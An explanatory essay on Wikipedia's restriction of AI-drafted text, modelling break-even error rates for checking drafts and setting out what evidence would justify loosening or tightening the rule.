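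Outside Wikipedia, some of the praise for the ban relied on selected errors. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) describes an opinion piece in Digital Journal that called AI "a huge global error factory". The piece's evidence was a link to a Google News search for "AI content errors", which would bring up stories about errors even if such errors were rare.

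### When AI drafting saves time

Suppose an editor needs 60 minutes to research and write a passage. A model can draft one in seconds, but the editor needs 40 minutes to check the draft against its sources. If the draft is faulty, the editor throws it away and writes the passage afresh. When a share *p* of drafts is faulty, the average time per passage in minutes is:

40 + 60*p*

This is less than 60 only if *p* is below one-third. At an error rate of 10%, AI drafting takes 46 minutes on average and saves 14. At 50%, it takes 70 minutes and wastes 10.

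The break-even rate changes with the time needed to check a draft and to fix a faulty one. If writing takes *w* minutes, checking takes *c* and fixing takes *r*, AI drafting saves time when *p* is less than (*w* − *c*)/*r*. With *w* at 60 minutes:

| Minutes to check | Minutes to fix a faulty draft | AI drafting saves time if |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | fewer than 67% are faulty |
| 40 | 60 | fewer than 33% are faulty |
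| 40 | 30 | fewer than 67% are faulty |
| 50 | 60 | fewer than 17% are faulty |
| 70 | any | never |

These rates are per passage. If each passage has five cited claims that fail independently, and one failed claim makes the passage faulty, a failure rate of about 8% per claim makes a third of passages faulty. An editor who heard that "92% of claims check out" might not realize that the model stops saving time at roughly that rate.

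The last row may describe Wiki Education's experience. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organization's staff spent more time trying to verify AI-generated articles than they would have needed to research and write the articles themselves. If checking always takes longer than writing, AI drafting isn't worthwhile at any error rate, because even a draft with no errors has to be checked.

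But the staff were checking articles that were mostly bad, and bad text probably takes longer to check. A checker can stop reading a source once they find a sentence that supports the claim, but they may have to read all of it to conclude that nothing does. Suppose a sound passage takes 30 minutes to check and a faulty one takes 80. If 90% of passages are faulty, checking takes 75 minutes on average, which is longer than writing. If 10% are faulty, checking takes 35 minutes on average, and rewriting the faulty passages brings the total to 41. Wiki Education's experience is therefore strong evidence against using the kind of drafts it saw, but it doesn't show that checking would take longer than writing if the drafts were much better.

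The calculation also treats everyone's time as one total. But a contributor might spend two minutes pasting in an unchecked draft and leave a reviewer to spend 40 minutes on it. The contributor saves 58 minutes even if every draft is faulty, so they have little reason to stop. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to "clean up after them". A restriction is one way to enforce that contract when contributors can produce text faster than others can check it.

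### The case against a blanket rule

Jonathan Zimmerman, OKA's founder, calls the volunteers' frustration legitimate but argues in *Ten thousand translated articles* that a blanket restriction "forecloses the kind of careful, disclosed, community-governed experimentation" that OKA does. Zimmerman has an interest in the outcome, though the exception for translation lets OKA's main work continue. His objection is serious because the editors adopted the rule without knowing the overall error rate of AI-assisted text, and the rule makes that rate harder to measure. If careful users stop using AI or stop disclosing it, volunteers will see even less of the sound AI-assisted text.

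A blanket ban also stops useful work. Suppose careful editors would produce 200 AI-assisted passages, 4% of them faulty, and careless ones would produce 800, half of them faulty. About 41% of all the passages would be faulty. With the times in the first example, AI drafting would take over 64 minutes per passage on average, so banning it would save time overall. But the careful editors' passages would take only about 42 minutes each, so letting only those editors use AI would save 59 hours more than banning everyone.

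It is hard to tell which editors are careful before anyone has checked their work. Wikipedia could require editors to apply for permission and show a record of well-sourced writing, but volunteers would have to review the applications and watch for abuse. If that took more than 59 hours, the simple ban would be better.

The time comparison can also be unfair to AI when nobody would otherwise write the passage. An editor who spends 40 minutes checking a sound draft about a neglected subject gives readers something they didn't have, though they gain only if someone does the checking. Zimmerman argues similarly that translations can attract editors who would improve an existing article but wouldn't start one.

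AI can save editors time on work other than writing article text. Netha Hussain, a physician who edits medical articles, said on a panel at the 2026 Wikimania conference that AI had given her "lots and lots of time" (transcript, *The State of Wikimedia and AI*, 2026). Her examples were routine work on categories and infoboxes (the summary boxes beside articles) and building her own tools. These benefits are a good reason to keep the rule narrow, but they don't show that AI drafting would also save time.

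Hussain also said that AI translations into Malayalam, her first language, were sometimes useless. Error rates probably differ a great deal between languages, so a rule on AI text that suits English Wikipedia may not suit another edition.

Another objection is that the rule could outlast the models that prompted it. According to Kitson, Jimmy Wales acknowledged in June 2026 that models had improved but said that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough". At Wikimania in July, he urged editors not to let anger at poor AI text keep them from seeing productive uses, and said he expected to see AI bots working with the community's approval. These positions are compatible, since editors can refuse to let AI edit unsupervised today and still test it on particular jobs.

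A restriction can still be reasonable after models improve. Suppose a new model lowers the share of faulty passages from 30% to 20%, but its errors are subtler, so checking takes 50 minutes instead of 40. The average time rises from 58 minutes to 62, and AI drafting goes from saving a little time to wasting a little.

### What to do when the rate is unknown

A community that doesn't know the error rate still has to choose a rule. Suppose its members think the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. In the first example, AI drafting would then take either 46 or 76 minutes per passage, an average of 61. Writing without AI takes 60, so allowing AI drafting and banning it would be almost equally good choices.

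Finding out the error rate would be much better than allowing or banning AI drafting without knowing it. If the editors allowed AI drafting when the rate was 10% and banned it when the rate was 60%, passages would take 53 minutes on average, 7 minutes less than under a permanent ban. Over 1,000 passages, this would save about 117 hours. Checking 30 randomly chosen drafts would take about 20 hours and would almost certainly distinguish the two rates. So even if the editors are right to ban AI text for now, not testing it could be a mistake.

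Different decisions need different amounts of evidence:

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Require editors to check AI text before they post it | Proof that serious faults occur |
| Limit how much text a person or agent can add in a day | Reviewers' available hours and the time per check |
| Ban AI drafting because it wastes time | A lower limit on the error rate that is above break-even |
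| Let an AI program edit without review | A low upper limit on the error rate, and the severity of its errors |
| Prefer one model to another, or human text to AI text, for accuracy | Measured rates for both under the same check |
| Keep Wikipedia human-written on principle | None about errors |

If a ban is based on wasted time and the break-even failure rate is 33%, editors don't need to know whether the true rate is 50% or 90%. Wiki Education's audit may already be enough to show that the rate is at least 33% for whole articles by its participants, but only if its detector caught at least half of their AI-assisted articles. If it caught fewer, the lower limit on the failure rate drops below 33%. Even a high failure rate might not justify a ban if most of the failed articles needed only a quick repair.

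Before allowing AI to edit without review, editors need an upper limit on its error rate. If they checked a random sample of 3,000 independent AI copyedits and found no changes of meaning, the true rate of such changes would probably be below 0.1%. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm an error could do. A community might accept one wrong street name in 1,000 edits but not one false accusation against a living person. Severe errors can justify a strict rule even when they are rare, but the rate still matters, because one such accusation in 1,000 edits is a much bigger problem than one in a billion.

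Wikipedia already uses thresholds of this kind for vandalism. Chris Albon, who directs machine learning at the Wikimedia Foundation, explained at Wikimania that each community sets how high the estimated probability of vandalism must be before a tool called AutoModerator undoes an edit. On Turkish Wikipedia, the threshold is about 0.985. If the tool's probabilities are accurate, fewer than 1.5% of the edits it undoes there are legitimate. A community can't choose a threshold sensibly unless someone has checked how often the edits given each probability are actually vandalism.

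### What could justify revising the rule

If volunteers reported fewer AI errors, that would be weak grounds for relaxing the guideline, because reports could fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. An impressive AI-written article wouldn't be enough either, since someone may have picked it from many bad ones. The best evidence would be a random sample of finished passages that editors produced with a current model, with a record of the time they spent and the severity of any errors.

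The editors should agree on a standard before seeing the results. For example, they might allow approved editors to draft history sections with AI if fewer than 20% of passages are faulty, none of the sampled errors is severe, and checking takes at most 40 minutes. If 10 of 100 independent passages were faulty, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, so the trial would meet the first condition. The permission should cover only the task and kind of editor tested, because the trial wouldn't show how beginners would do with biographies.

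A permission could also expire after a year unless somebody repeats the check. At Wikimania, Albon recommended many small experiments with AI over large multi-year bets, because even people at the leading AI companies can't predict how it will develop. An expiry date would suit that approach and require editors to check again when a new model changed the kinds of errors they faced.

The community could instead write a rule that doesn't depend on the model. For example, it could require every contributor to quote the supporting passage for each claim, as Wiki Education does for flagged text. Reviewers might then spend 10 minutes comparing quotations with claims instead of 40 minutes searching the sources. They would still have to open some sources, because a chatbot can invent a quotation too.

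New evidence could also justify a stricter rule. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes about Wikipedia, told Adair that the March guideline wasn't strict enough. Volunteers could test the exception for copyediting by comparing a random sample of AI copyedits with the text before each edit. If one in 20 changed the meaning of a sentence, and editors were missing those changes in their own reviews, that would be a good reason to narrow the exception.
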